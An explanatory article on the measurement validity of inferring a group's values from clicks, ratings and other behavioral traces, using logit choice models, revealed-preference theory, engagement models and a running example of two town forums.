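# Measurement validity when inferring group values from behavioral traces

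## What does it mean to infer a group's values from its behavior?

Online platforms, AI developers and social scientists often estimate what people care about from records of what they clicked, bought, rated or let stand. They then use the estimates to describe whole groups, such as the members of a forum or the users in one country. Measurement validity concerns whether the evidence supports such a description. Psychologists and education researchers developed the idea for tests and questionnaires, where every item, unlike a click, is written to measure something.

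Suppose two towns, Eastfield and Millbrook, each have an online forum. Some posts are civil and others are rude; some are about the town and others are about national news. An analyst uses a month of clicks from each forum and a statistical model of choice to estimate how much civil tone and local relevance each raise the chance that a member opens a post. The estimates for civil tone are 0.7 in Eastfield and 0.4 in Millbrook, and those for local relevance are 0.2 and 0.5. On the scale such models commonly use, 0.7 means that a civil tone about doubles the odds of a click, and 0.4 means that it raises them by about half. The analyst concludes that Eastfield "values civility more".

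Each click here is a behavioral trace, a record of something a person did. Shares, replies, ratings and reading time are also traces, and traces of people interacting with content on a platform are usually called "engagement". Civil tone and local relevance are attributes, which are properties of an item that may affect how people respond to it. The 0.7 and the 0.4 are attribute weights, estimates of how much an attribute changes the chance that people choose an item (or, where the data are ratings, how much it changes the rating). A weight summarizes how members behaved, given the posts the forum showed them. If the analyst did the statistics properly, civil posts in Eastfield were more likely to attract a click that month than rude posts of equal local relevance.

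The analyst's conclusion adds three claims to that summary. The first is that the weight measures a value, so 0.7 reflects how much Eastfield's members care about civility and not something else that also leads people to open civil posts. The second is that the value is stable, so the conclusion should still hold next spring, or in a thread about a school closure. The third, implied by the word "more", is that 0.7 and 0.4 are comparable, so members who cared equally about civility would have produced the same number in either forum.

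These can fail separately. Eastfield's members might open civil posts out of a dependable habit, in which case the weight would be stable but wouldn't measure a value. Or the weights might track concern for civility well enough inside each forum, but the comparison could still fail because Eastfield's app displays the first lines of every post while Millbrook's displays only a headline, and members can't favor a tone they haven't seen yet. The comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a value have the same distribution of responses, whatever their group.

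### What counts as a value

Researchers who work on recommender systems, the software that selects what appears in a feed, tend to use "value" broadly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from design research, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Its list of values for such systems includes privacy, tolerance, tradition and entertainment.

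The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies much of the work on reading values from digital data, defines values more strictly. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes them as beliefs with strong ties to feeling. They refer to desirable goals, apply across particular actions and situations, and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. People rank their values by importance, and this relative importance guides action. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security.

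Civility is not one of Schwartz's ten values, but he lists politeness as one expression of conformity, which he defines as restraint of impulses likely to upset others or violate social expectations. A preference for civil posts could just as easily come from benevolence, or from tolerance, which he places under universalism. A preference for locally relevant posts is even harder to classify. It might express a concern for the security of one's surroundings, or just a practical need for information, such as whether a bridge is open.

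The requirement that values transcend situations causes the analyst the most trouble. One member opens civil posts tonight because they had a bad day and want something soothing, but that want may be gone by morning. Another habitually reads the forum's Sunday columnist, who happens to be courteous. A third likes complete sentences and dislikes capital letters, a style that tends to accompany a civil tone, but would be just as content with a grammatical insult. All three raise Eastfield's weight, though none has shown any sign of holding civility as a standard they would also apply at a town meeting or to their own children.

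A click can give more direct evidence of a preference, a ranking of one option above another, than of a value. Researchers call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from a choice and "stated" when the person reports it. Opening a civil post reveals, at most, a preference for that post over the others on the screen.

Schwartz's warning about surveys also applies to behavioral traces. He calls it hazardous to infer basic values from answers to specific attitude questions, because several values may lie behind any one answer. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the country's most important goal is probably expressing openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government could give the same answer. Answers to specific questions also depend on current conditions. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues on a four-item survey scale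 that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists". Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the number of people in each class, and the jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high. A click depends on its circumstances at least as much as an answer to a survey item about prices does. The remedy he describes for surveys is to ask many questions across many domains and look for an underlying consistency, which may not exist. For the forums, that would mean looking well beyond one month of one feed.

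A low weight on a value is likewise weak evidence that the group cares little about it. Schwartz (2022) notes that the influence of values on everyday decisions is rarely conscious, and that a value affects action only when it is both relevant in the context and important to the person. Most behavior also involves trade-offs among several values. A Millbrook member who cares a lot about civility may still open a rude post because it contains the only account of last night's council vote.

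### Constructs, indicators and the two ways a number can go wrong

Nobody can directly observe how much Eastfield cares about civility. Measurement researchers call an unobserved quality like this a construct. Its indicators are the observed responses they treat as evidence of it. For example, socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one of its indicators. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a measurement model as a statistical model that links constructs to observable data. The analyst of the two forums has a model of clicks but no explicit model of how caring about civility leads to clicking. The conclusion about Eastfield therefore assumes that the weight and the value are the same thing.

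Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If the analyst divides the month's clicks at random into two halves and estimates a weight of 0.72 from one and 0.68 from the other, the weight is reliable in at least this respect. If the estimates are 1.1 and 0.3, there is little point in interpreting the weight. Reliability concerns repeated measurement of an unchanged construct, so it does not establish that the value is stable over time. A civility weight that falls between January and June could reflect measurement error, a change in what members were arguing about, or a real change in what they care about.

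A highly reliable score can still be misinterpreted. A taste for tidy grammar could produce 0.7 every month for years. Whether 0.7 is evidence of concern for civility is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies, attaches validity to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, and rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". On that view, asking whether 0.7 is valid makes sense only for a specific interpretation and use. It may well be a sound basis for predicting next week's clicks in Eastfield, but using it to tell a newspaper that Eastfield is the more civil-minded town requires different evidence, and considerably more of it.

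### Who draws these inferences, and what they decide

Recommender systems infer what people value from their behavior at the largest scale. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which reports on a September 2020 workshop, traces how these systems came to depend on behavior. GroupLens, a 1990s system for the discussion network Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later asked for star ratings. It was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Most systems now combine clicks, comments, watch time and other traces in a formula that decides what people see. Designers weight each type of behavior by how strong a sign of value they take it to be. These weights differ from the analyst's, which apply to attributes of posts.

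Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the article was valuable to the reader. Clickbait, as Partnership on AI points out, gets clicks without providing that value. Users could in principle correct the system by adjusting its controls, but workshop participants who ran recommenders said that only one or two percent of their users ever did.

Developers of language models have begun to use traces similarly, to fit a model to a particular community. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, start from the replies that a community accepts, engages with and allows to persist. They convert each reply into a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. A new reply counts as preferred if it lands where accepted replies to similar posts are dense, and they train the model toward such replies. To check the signal, they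 tested how often, in pairs of replies from seven Reddit communities, the reply in the denser region was also the one that members had voted up. The two matched in 57 to 72 percent of pairs, depending on the community, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 65 to 80 percent for a model trained on labeled preferences. Votes are themselves behavioral traces, so this shows that one trace predicts another, which is useful, but it does not show that either measures a value. Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to eating-disorder support groups and to Russian-language forums that document a conflict, where collecting explicit judgments is costly or ethically fraught. In these settings, the inference determines how a model will talk to vulnerable people.

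Social scientists and psychologists mostly want to describe people. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) includes an analysis of Schwartz's values in the text of online communities, which it offers as a complement to surveys, not a replacement. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to infer values from people's traces and shows each person the values they have presented in different relationships.

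*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of inferred values against people's own answers. It used a month of browsing or phone data from 7,633 US adults, who also completed questionnaires on Schwartz's values and on moral foundations (concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty). The models could tell a person in the upper half on a value from one in the lower half about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figures were 58 to 67 percent for moral foundations and 90 percent for gender. The result is now mostly of historical interest because the models used the names of websites and apps, but not the content people read there.

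Newer systems do interpret content. In *Behavior2Value*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,440 purchase episodes from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Each episode covers a completed order and the buyer's activity in the same product category over the preceding day, with an average of 341 actions. The task is to identify which of 28 consumer values, such as brand trust or price sensitivity, the episode displays. Their model chose the same primary value as a panel of three psychology experts in 65 percent of test episodes. Nobody asked the buyers about their values, so this figure measures only how often the model and the experts interpreted the same behavior alike. A day of shopping for one kind of product is also weak evidence of a value, which Hou and colleagues define as a stable belief.

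They recognize part of the problem. An expensive purchase need not mean that the buyer is indifferent to price, and reading reviews need not mean fear of risk. So their model can label the evidence for a value as insufficient, as well as label the behavior as supporting the value or not. When they removed the "insufficient" cases from the training data, accuracy on the primary value dropped from 65 to 60 percent. The option to withhold judgment improved the remaining judgments, at least by the experts' standards. The analyst of the two forums included no such option in the weights.

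### A group's average and a group's value

"Eastfield values civility" could mean that its members do, on the whole, or that Eastfield stands for civility as a community. Schwartz's concept of values covers both. *Values, Social Psychology of* reports that he defines values as guiding principles in the life of a person or group, and *Schwartz Value Theory* treats values at both the individual and national levels. The analyst's data are evidence about the members' values, but only weak evidence about the community's.

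Eastfield's 0.7 is a kind of average. It could be about the same if every member mildly favored civil posts, or if half the members strongly favored them and the other half didn't care. In the second case, the conclusion is true of only half the forum. Unless the analyst corrects for this, the average is also taken over clicks rather than people, so if a tenth of the members produce most of the clicks, their preferences largely determine the result.

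A value that a group holds collectively leaves other evidence: a rule that members agreed on, moderators who enforce it, newcomers who are told about it, and people who appeal to it in arguments even when they have just broken it. A forum can have all of this and still get a low weight for that value. For example, Millbrook's moderators might delete every seriously abusive post within minutes. Its members would then choose only between polite and curt posts, so tone would make little difference to what they open, and the analyst would report that Millbrook cares less about civility than Eastfield does.

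Gerard and Volkova say explicitly that acceptance in a community is not endorsement or consent. The signal reflects active members, moderators and the platform's design, and it may encode the values of those who hold power there. Silent readers and people who have left contribute nothing to it, although a model tuned on it may well answer them too. A member who quit Eastfield's forum over the insults cared enough about civility to leave, but their clicks are missing from the month of data behind the 0.7.

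## How do clicks, choices and ratings become attribute weights?

Eastfield's 0.7 for civility came from a statistical model, and a different model applied to the same month of clicks might have produced a different number, or none. Analysts usually use the conditional logit model. Train (2003), in *Logit*, describes logit as the easiest choice model to use and the most common, and attributes its popularity to a formula that is fairly easy to compute and interpret.

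### From choices to weights

The analyst starts with one record per click: who clicked, which post they opened, and which other posts were on the screen. Each post gets a code for every attribute, here 1 for civil and 0 for rude, and 1 for local and 0 for national. The model then supposes that each post has some utility for the member, meaning how attractive it is to that person at that moment, and that the member opens the post with the highest utility. Suppose the true weights are 1.0 for civil tone and 0.5 for local relevance. Then

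utility = V + error, where V = 1.0 × civil + 0.5 × local

The error covers everything that affects the choice but isn't in the analyst's records, such as the photo, the author or the member's bad day. McFadden treats it this way in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*. Members may know exactly why they opened a post, and their choices look partly random only because the analyst can't see all the reasons.

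Because the errors are unknown, the model gives probabilities. If they are independent of one another and follow a particular lopsided bell curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the chance that a member opens post i is

P(choose i) = exp(V_i) / sum of exp(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the posts on the screen. Take a civil post about national news, with V = 1.0, next to a rude post about the town, with V = 0.5. The exponentials are 2.718 and 1.649, so the civil post wins 2.718 / 4.367, or 62.2 percent of the time. Against a plain post, one that is neither civil nor local, V is 1.0 against 0 and the civil post wins 2.718 / 3.718, or 73.1 percent of the time. With all three on the screen, the shares are 50.6 percent for the civil post, 30.7 for the local one and 18.6 for the plain one.

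An analyst has to work backward from percentages to weights. With two posts on the screen, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference between their V's. People choose the civil post over the plain one by 73.1% to 26.9%. Those odds are 2.72, and their logarithm is 1.0, which is the weight for civil tone. People choose the civil post over the local one by 62.2% to 37.8%. Those odds are 1.65, and their logarithm is 0.5. The weight for local relevance is therefore 0.5 lower than the weight for civil tone, or 0.5.

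*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces this method to Joseph Berkson's 1944 work. The method requires many repetitions of the same choice, but a real feed rarely shows the same screen twice. In that case, analysts instead use maximum likelihood, in which software searches for the weights that would make the recorded clicks most probable. For the logit model, this search has only one peak, so it can't settle on a second-best answer. More choices make the estimate more precise. If the 73.1 percent came from 100 pairs of posts, the standard error of the civility weight would be about 0.23, and with 1,000 pairs it would be about 0.07.

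Those standard errors assume the model is correct, and some of its assumptions are doubtful on a forum. Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, explains the best-known problem with an old example about buses. Half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus, and the bus riders don't care about the color. If the blue bus stops running, its riders should move to the red one, so that half the commuters still take the train and half take the bus. But the model predicts two train riders for every bus rider, because it fixes the ratio between any two options regardless of what else is available. The same problem arises with two posts about the same council vote, since a member who has opened one has little reason to open the other. If local news tends to arrive in duplicates, the weight for local relevance will probably come out too low.

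The basic model also gives every member the same weights. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2020) describes the mixed logit, which estimates the average of each weight and how much it varies between people. This model could show that half of Eastfield strongly favors civil posts while the other half is indifferent.

The weights also depend on which options the analyst assumes each person had. Overgoor, Supaniratisai and Ugander (2020), in *Scaling choice models of relational social data*, applied choice models to 501 million public transactions among 25 million accounts on the payment platform Venmo. They treated each payment as a choice of one account over all the others. The standard model assumes that people know all their options, which is obviously false here, and it produced extreme weights that were hard to interpret.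 The results made more sense when they separated payments within a person's own network neighborhood from payments outside it and gave each kind its own set of options. People tended to pay accounts in their neighborhood that had paid them, while payments outside it went mainly to accounts that already had many connections. The forum analyst likewise needs data on the members' exposure, meaning the posts each of them was shown.

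Even when all of this holds, the weights are relative. If every post on a screen becomes more attractive by the same amount, the probability of clicking each one doesn't change, so the clicks contain no information about how much members like the feed as a whole. The unit of measurement isn't fixed either. As Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model*, the data determine only the product of each weight and a scale parameter, which analysts set to 1 by convention. The estimated weights therefore all shrink together as choices become more random.

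Ratings are simpler to analyze than choices because members judge each post separately. If they give each post one to five stars, the analyst can use ordinary linear regression, which predicts the rating as a baseline plus a weighted sum of attributes. A weight of 0.3 on civility means that civil posts average 0.3 stars more than rude posts with the same other recorded attributes. However, the analyst must assume that the step from one star to two means as much as the step from four to five.

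### Many behaviors, one hidden judgment

Someone who opens a post, reads it for 20 seconds and shares it provides more evidence than someone who only opens it. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) built a model for Twitter that combines such evidence. They used three days of interactions with notifications that Twitter's algorithms had chosen, such as a message that several accounts had liked a tweet.

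Their model supposes that a person either values a tweet or doesn't. Nobody observes this directly (it is a latent variable), but it affects how likely the person is to open the notification, reply, retweet and so on. "Value" here means a judgment of a single tweet, which is much narrower than a value in Schwartz's sense. The model estimates the probability that the person valued the tweet, given everything they did with it.

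Behavior counts alone can't produce that probability, because people could retweet out of approval or outrage and leave the same counts. Milli and colleagues therefore rely on one behavior whose meaning they assume, which they call an anchor. They chose clicking the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody who clicks it values the tweet.

Some invented numbers show how the anchor works. Suppose that 4 percent of people who open a notification they don't value click "See less often", but only 0.2 percent of people who open a notification and retweet the tweet do. Anyone who values a tweet never clicks the button, so all the clicks in the second group come from retweeters who didn't value the tweet. If those retweeters also click at a rate of 4 percent, they make up 5 percent of all retweeters, and the other 95 percent valued what they shared.

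For this to work, clicking the button must give information about whether the person valued the tweet, whatever else they did. No other recorded behavior can depend on the click, which is plausible because people usually click the button last. And once someone has clicked it, knowing that they opened the notification beforehand must give no further information about whether they valued the tweet.

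The 4 percent is the weak point, since Twitter had no list of people who didn't value a tweet. Milli and colleagues instead used older data on notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of those an algorithm had selected. They call this approach heuristic and advise using it with care. If Twitter had tuned the algorithm to attract clicks, people might click on its selections more often without valuing them more.

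The table gives the estimated probability that a person valued a tweet, given the behavior in the left column. The model starts with a probability of 0.5 before accounting for any behavior. The middle columns come from simpler versions of the model that Milli and colleagues tried and rejected.

| Behavior | Behaviors unrelated except through value | No link from opening or clicking to "See less often" | Full model |
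|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favorite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stay more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

In the second version, a click counted as evidence against value because clicks and "See less often" tend to occur together. People often have to look at a tweet before they know they want fewer like it. Once the model included the connection between clicks and "See less often", clicks became weak evidence of value.

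All three versions rank retweets above replies and replies above clicks, so that order doesn't depend much on the details of the model, but the numbers do. For example, staying for more than 20 seconds is strong evidence against value in the first version, but better evidence of value than a retweet in the full model. Milli and colleagues also judged the versions partly by whether the results matched their expectations, so the final ranking doesn't independently confirm those expectations. The ranking is one of several kinds of evidence they say such a measure needs.

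These weights apply to behaviors, not to attributes of content. To get a civility weight, the analyst would also have to replace the click with the estimated probability of value and measure how much that probability rises when a post is civil. This might well be better than using clicks alone, though it would still rely on every assumption about the button. The analyst would also need to update the estimates regularly. Milli and colleagues point out that when Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence that the user valued it.

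### Treating what a community accepts as what it prefers

Density-Guided Response Optimization, a method Gerard and Volkova published in March 2026, uses only the density of accepted replies around a new reply, without an anchor or a list of attributes.

Given a new post, the software finds the 150 most similar posts in the community's history, collects the replies to them and computes, for each possible new reply,

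score = log of the average of K(new reply, old reply)

where K is 1 for two replies at the same point in the space of texts and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The software then ranks pairs of candidate replies by score and passes them to a standard training method, direct preference optimization, which teaches a language model to favor the higher-ranked reply in each pair.

In the seven Reddit communities, the denser reply matched members' votes 57 to 72 percent of the time. To test whether context matters, Gerard and Volkova instead compared each reply with 1,000 random replies from the whole community, and accuracy ranged from 49 to 68 percent. It fell from 65 to 49 percent in a forum about science fiction, but only from 71 to 68 percent in one about human resources. Density also predicted votes better where voters agreed more strongly, with a pooled correlation of 0.48. Within individual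 communities, this correlation was statistically significant in four of the seven.

The pool of old replies in that test included ones that members had voted down relative to others, with no record of the votes. This affects what "accepted" means, because density measured what people in the community commonly wrote and moderators did not remove. It is interesting that density predicts votes at all, but it is far from a record of approval.

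The communities without preference labels had much more data, and their signs of acceptance varied. Gerard and Volkova used upvotes and comment-thread depth for 9.2 million Reddit posts about eating disorders, and likes and reposts for 8.3 million posts on the Russian platform VK. Language models judging relevance and authenticity preferred the density-trained model's replies to an untuned model's in 72 to 81 percent of comparisons. The density-trained model had only a small advantage over a model trained simply to imitate the community's text, winning 54 to 58 percent of comparisons. (For the Reddit groups, the paper gives 53.8 percent in one place and 58.8 in another.) This second comparison is more informative because both models had the same data. The judges agreed with the majority of three human experts in 78 percent of 200 sampled cases.

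Gerard and Volkova openly state their central assumption that the replies a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to be the ones it prefers. Moderation makes this assumption less reliable. If Millbrook's moderators delete every insult, insults will be rare in the archive and will have a low density, whether or not members wanted to write them.

A missing or rare kind of reply is at least as hard to interpret. It may be rare because members dislike it, because few of them know enough to write it, or because nobody has thought of it yet, and the method gives it a low score in every case. A common reply may be one that most readers only tolerate. The method also has to rank replies even when it has no useful evidence for comparing them. In one exchange about whether pharmacies could safely sell their own versions of the drug semaglutide, it ranked a definition of the keto diet above a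 pharmacist's question about the shortage. Neither was a good reply, and both were very different from anything the community had written in similar threads.

The method produces no weight for civility because a reply's position in the space reflects topic, wording and tone together. An analyst could get a kind of civility score by scoring a courteous and a rude version of the same reply and taking the difference. That difference would measure resemblance to the archive, whereas the logit weight measures an effect on what people choose.

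### When attributes travel together or go missing

The forum analyst recorded tone and local relevance but not grammar, and some members who appear to favor civility may only want good grammar. Suppose that every civil post is grammatical and every rude one isn't. Weights of 1.0 for civility and 0 for grammar then predict the same clicks as weights of 0 and 1.0, or 0.5 each. More data of the same kind won't help, because the clicks determine only the sum of the two weights, not how it is divided between them.

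Real attributes rarely match so perfectly, but their weights are still hard to separate when they nearly match. Suppose that in 980 of 1,000 choices, one post is both courteous and grammatical and the other is neither, while in the remaining 20, one is courteous but ungrammatical and the other is grammatical but rude. Only those 20 choices contain information about which attribute matters more. The standard error would be about 0.07 for the sum of the weights and about 0.45 for the difference between them.

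If the analyst leaves out grammar, the civility weight includes part of grammar's effect. For ratings, the bias exactly equals the omitted attribute's effect multiplied by how much that attribute changes with the included one (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). Suppose civil tone adds 0.3 stars and good grammar adds 0.4, and 80 percent of civil posts have good grammar but only 30 percent of rude ones do. An analyst who ignores grammar will report 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5 stars for civility. Leaving out scandal would instead make the civility weight too low if members enjoy scandal and scandalous posts are usually rude.

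Knowing the direction of the bias can support a conclusion even when the missing attribute is unavailable. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) uses this reasoning to test whether recommendations favor Amazon's own products. If the estimated advantage is zero, and including any missing attribute could only lower it, then the recommendations don't favor Amazon's products. Similarly, if everything the forum analyst failed to record inflates the civility weight, the true weight is at most 0.7.

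A better remedy is to vary the attributes independently. Researchers can do this in a discrete choice experiment because they construct the options themselves. Pérez-Troncoso gives an example with medicines that differ in efficacy, side effects, dose, administration and price. These attributes allow 108 versions and 5,778 possible pairs, from which software selects a small, informative set of questions. A forum could do something similar by showing members courteous and rude versions of the same post at random, so that tone is no longer correlated with grammar or scandal.

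Randomization would fully protect a weight estimated from ratings, but not one estimated with a logit model. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, warns that logit estimates depend on omitted variables even when these are unrelated to the included ones, and *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) describes the same problem in medical experiments. In the earlier example, the members' true weights are 1.0 for civil tone and 0.5 for local relevance. If a photo adds 2.0 to a post's utility and a coin toss determines whether each post has one, members will choose civil posts over plain ones 67.1 percent of the time instead of 73.1, because the photo sometimes determines their choice. An analyst who doesn't record photos will estimate a civility weight of 0.71 and a local weight of 0.36. Both weights shrink by nearly the same proportion,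 so civility still counts for about twice as much as local relevance.

The 0.71 correctly describes how often civil posts win when photos vary, while 1.0 describes how they fare against posts that match them on photos. *Log Odds and Ends* concludes that an odds ratio is correct only for a given set of data and a given model. A published civility weight is therefore incomplete without a list of the other attributes in the model.

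In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) recommend reporting changes in probability rather than raw weights for models of how friendships form. They find that these changes are steadier than the weights when a researcher adds predictors to a model of the same data. In the forum example, civil tone raises a post's chance of being opened over a plain one from 50 to 67 percent, whether or not the analyst records photos, as long as the predictions average over the same mix of posts. If the mix changes, the result can too. In a month without photos, the same members would open the civil post 73 percent of the time.

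## Does choosing something show that a person values it?

The logit model assumes that members open whichever post attracts them most at that moment. It doesn't explain why the post attracts them or predict whether they will later be glad they read it. Economists and philosophers have argued since 1938 about how much a choice reveals about the person who makes it.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

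Paul Samuelson started the argument with a paper that tried to remove "utility" from economics because economists widely thought it could not be measured. According to Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. His central restriction was a consistency rule that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable should never buy the second when the first is affordable. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains of choices and proved that anyone who follows it shops as if to maximize some utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. These results restored utility to the theory, but only as a summary of what people chose.

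*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that consistency in this sense is a property of the choices themselves, regardless of motive. Someone who opens the rudest post every night is therefore choosing consistently, even if they regret it every morning.

Some economists define a preference as only a pattern in choices. On that definition, "Eastfield's members prefer civil posts" summarizes the click record without describing what the members think. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) is the best-known defense of relying on choice data. They argue that economic models predict choices and don't describe the brain, so evidence from psychology or brain scans can't refute them. This definition is enough for predicting clicks, but it doesn't support the claim that Eastfield values civility, because that claim is about what guides the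 members' judgments.

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma to object to equating preference with choice. Police hold two suspects separately, and each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Suppose that both stay silent because they think betrayal is wrong. An observer who equates preference with choice would conclude that the suspects care about each other's sentences. But they may care only about their own and still follow a rule against betrayal, a kind of motive Sen later called commitment. This is awkward for the analyst because the suspects' silence then reflects a value, their opposition to betrayal, while hiding their preference for a shorter sentence. A Millbrook member who opens a dull post about the sewer budget out of duty may likewise be acting on a value that hides a preference.

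A choice also depends on beliefs. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List explain that Franz goes to Starbucks because he prefers coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office doesn't. Daniel Hausman argued in 2000 that choices therefore reveal preferences only to an observer who knows what the chooser believes. Beck repeats the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Concluding that she likes wasabi would lead to poor predictions of what she will eat next. Forum members are often in Sam's position because they click on a post before reading it, so an insulting post with a courteous headline gets the same click as a courteous post.

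In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) accepts the point about beliefs but denies that it weakens the theory much. Thoma argues that economists must describe each option as the chooser understood it, including any perceived feature that would change the choice. Under that description, Sam chose "avocado", and her preference can still be just a pattern in what she picks.

Beck replies with another of Thoma's examples, a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting. An economist who observes her only on ordinary days will report that she always prefers coffee. This report accurately summarizes the observed choices, but it is wrong about how she decides and will wrongly predict that she drinks coffee before her next important meeting. Beck therefore prefers to treat preferences as states that cause choices, so that attributing a preference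 to someone rules out some ways they might be deciding. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that revealed preference theory doesn't need causes to explain choices because it can explain them by unifying them.

The analyst of the two forums doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even Thoma's version of the theory requires knowing what people thought they were choosing, and a click log doesn't contain that information.

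*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, 2008) lists five conditions that make people's choices more likely to depart from their actual interests: passive choice, complex options, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and benefits or drawbacks that arrive at different times. Retirement saving is a standard example, because many employees keep the plan in which their employer enrolled them. A feed meets at least three of the conditions if it loads the next post automatically, shows posts from authors competing for attention, and keeps people scrolling when they will later regret the lost sleep. The list is a good guide to when an analyst should distrust choices, but not to how much.

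### Why asking people is not a simple remedy

If clicks are unreliable, the analyst could ask members how much they care about civility. Economists have had good reasons to distrust the answers.

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. In *What the Polls Don't Show* (1993), C. Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves used counts of Protestants in an Ohio county and Catholics in 18 dioceses, and found that actual church attendance was about half of what Americans told pollsters. No similar count can check how much a person cares about civility, which most people would also like to be known for.

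Survey questions are often hypothetical as well, so a member can say that civility matters "very much" without giving anything up for it. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) covers 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what people actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, and in some studies the gap was far larger. Clicks, by contrast, involve trade-offs, which is the best argument for using them.

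Even honest people may not know why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. The study undermines revealed preference as much as it undermines self-reports, which it is usually cited against, because the shoppers chose a pair without actually preferring it.

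Survey answers probably overstate how much people hold the values they admire, while clicks tend to overstate how much people value whatever is tempting, prominent or easy.

### A model with two systems in one user

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats to learn their preferences and stock the kitchen. They warn that success at predicting behavior can hide a failure to learn what people prefer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this problem mathematically. In their model, the platform's only goal is its users' happiness, so any harm it does comes from misinterpreting their behavior rather than from pursuing profit at their expense.

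Each user has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current post. System 2 is deliberate, looks ahead, and decides whether to visit the platform at all. A session proceeds as follows:

1. The user views a post. While system 2 is still interested, a post gives it an average benefit of v. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
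2. After each post, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts bring it no benefit.
3. With probability p, the post appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the quality that makes people reach for another potato chip.
4. If the post doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 is in control and leaves if it has lost interest.

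On average, system 2 wants to see 1/(1 − q) posts. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Therefore

average posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so system 2 wants five posts. The table gives the results as the posts become more moreish.

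| Chance that a post appeals to system 1 | Average posts viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The user's engagement doubles while the benefit disappears, and then the user quits. An engineer who tracked only session lengths would see what looked like a long run of improvements and would not be able to explain why the user left.

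The same engineer could also have reached an average of eight posts per session by making the posts interesting for longer. If q rises to 0.875 and nothing appeals to system 1, sessions have the same average length, but the net benefit is 8 instead of 2.

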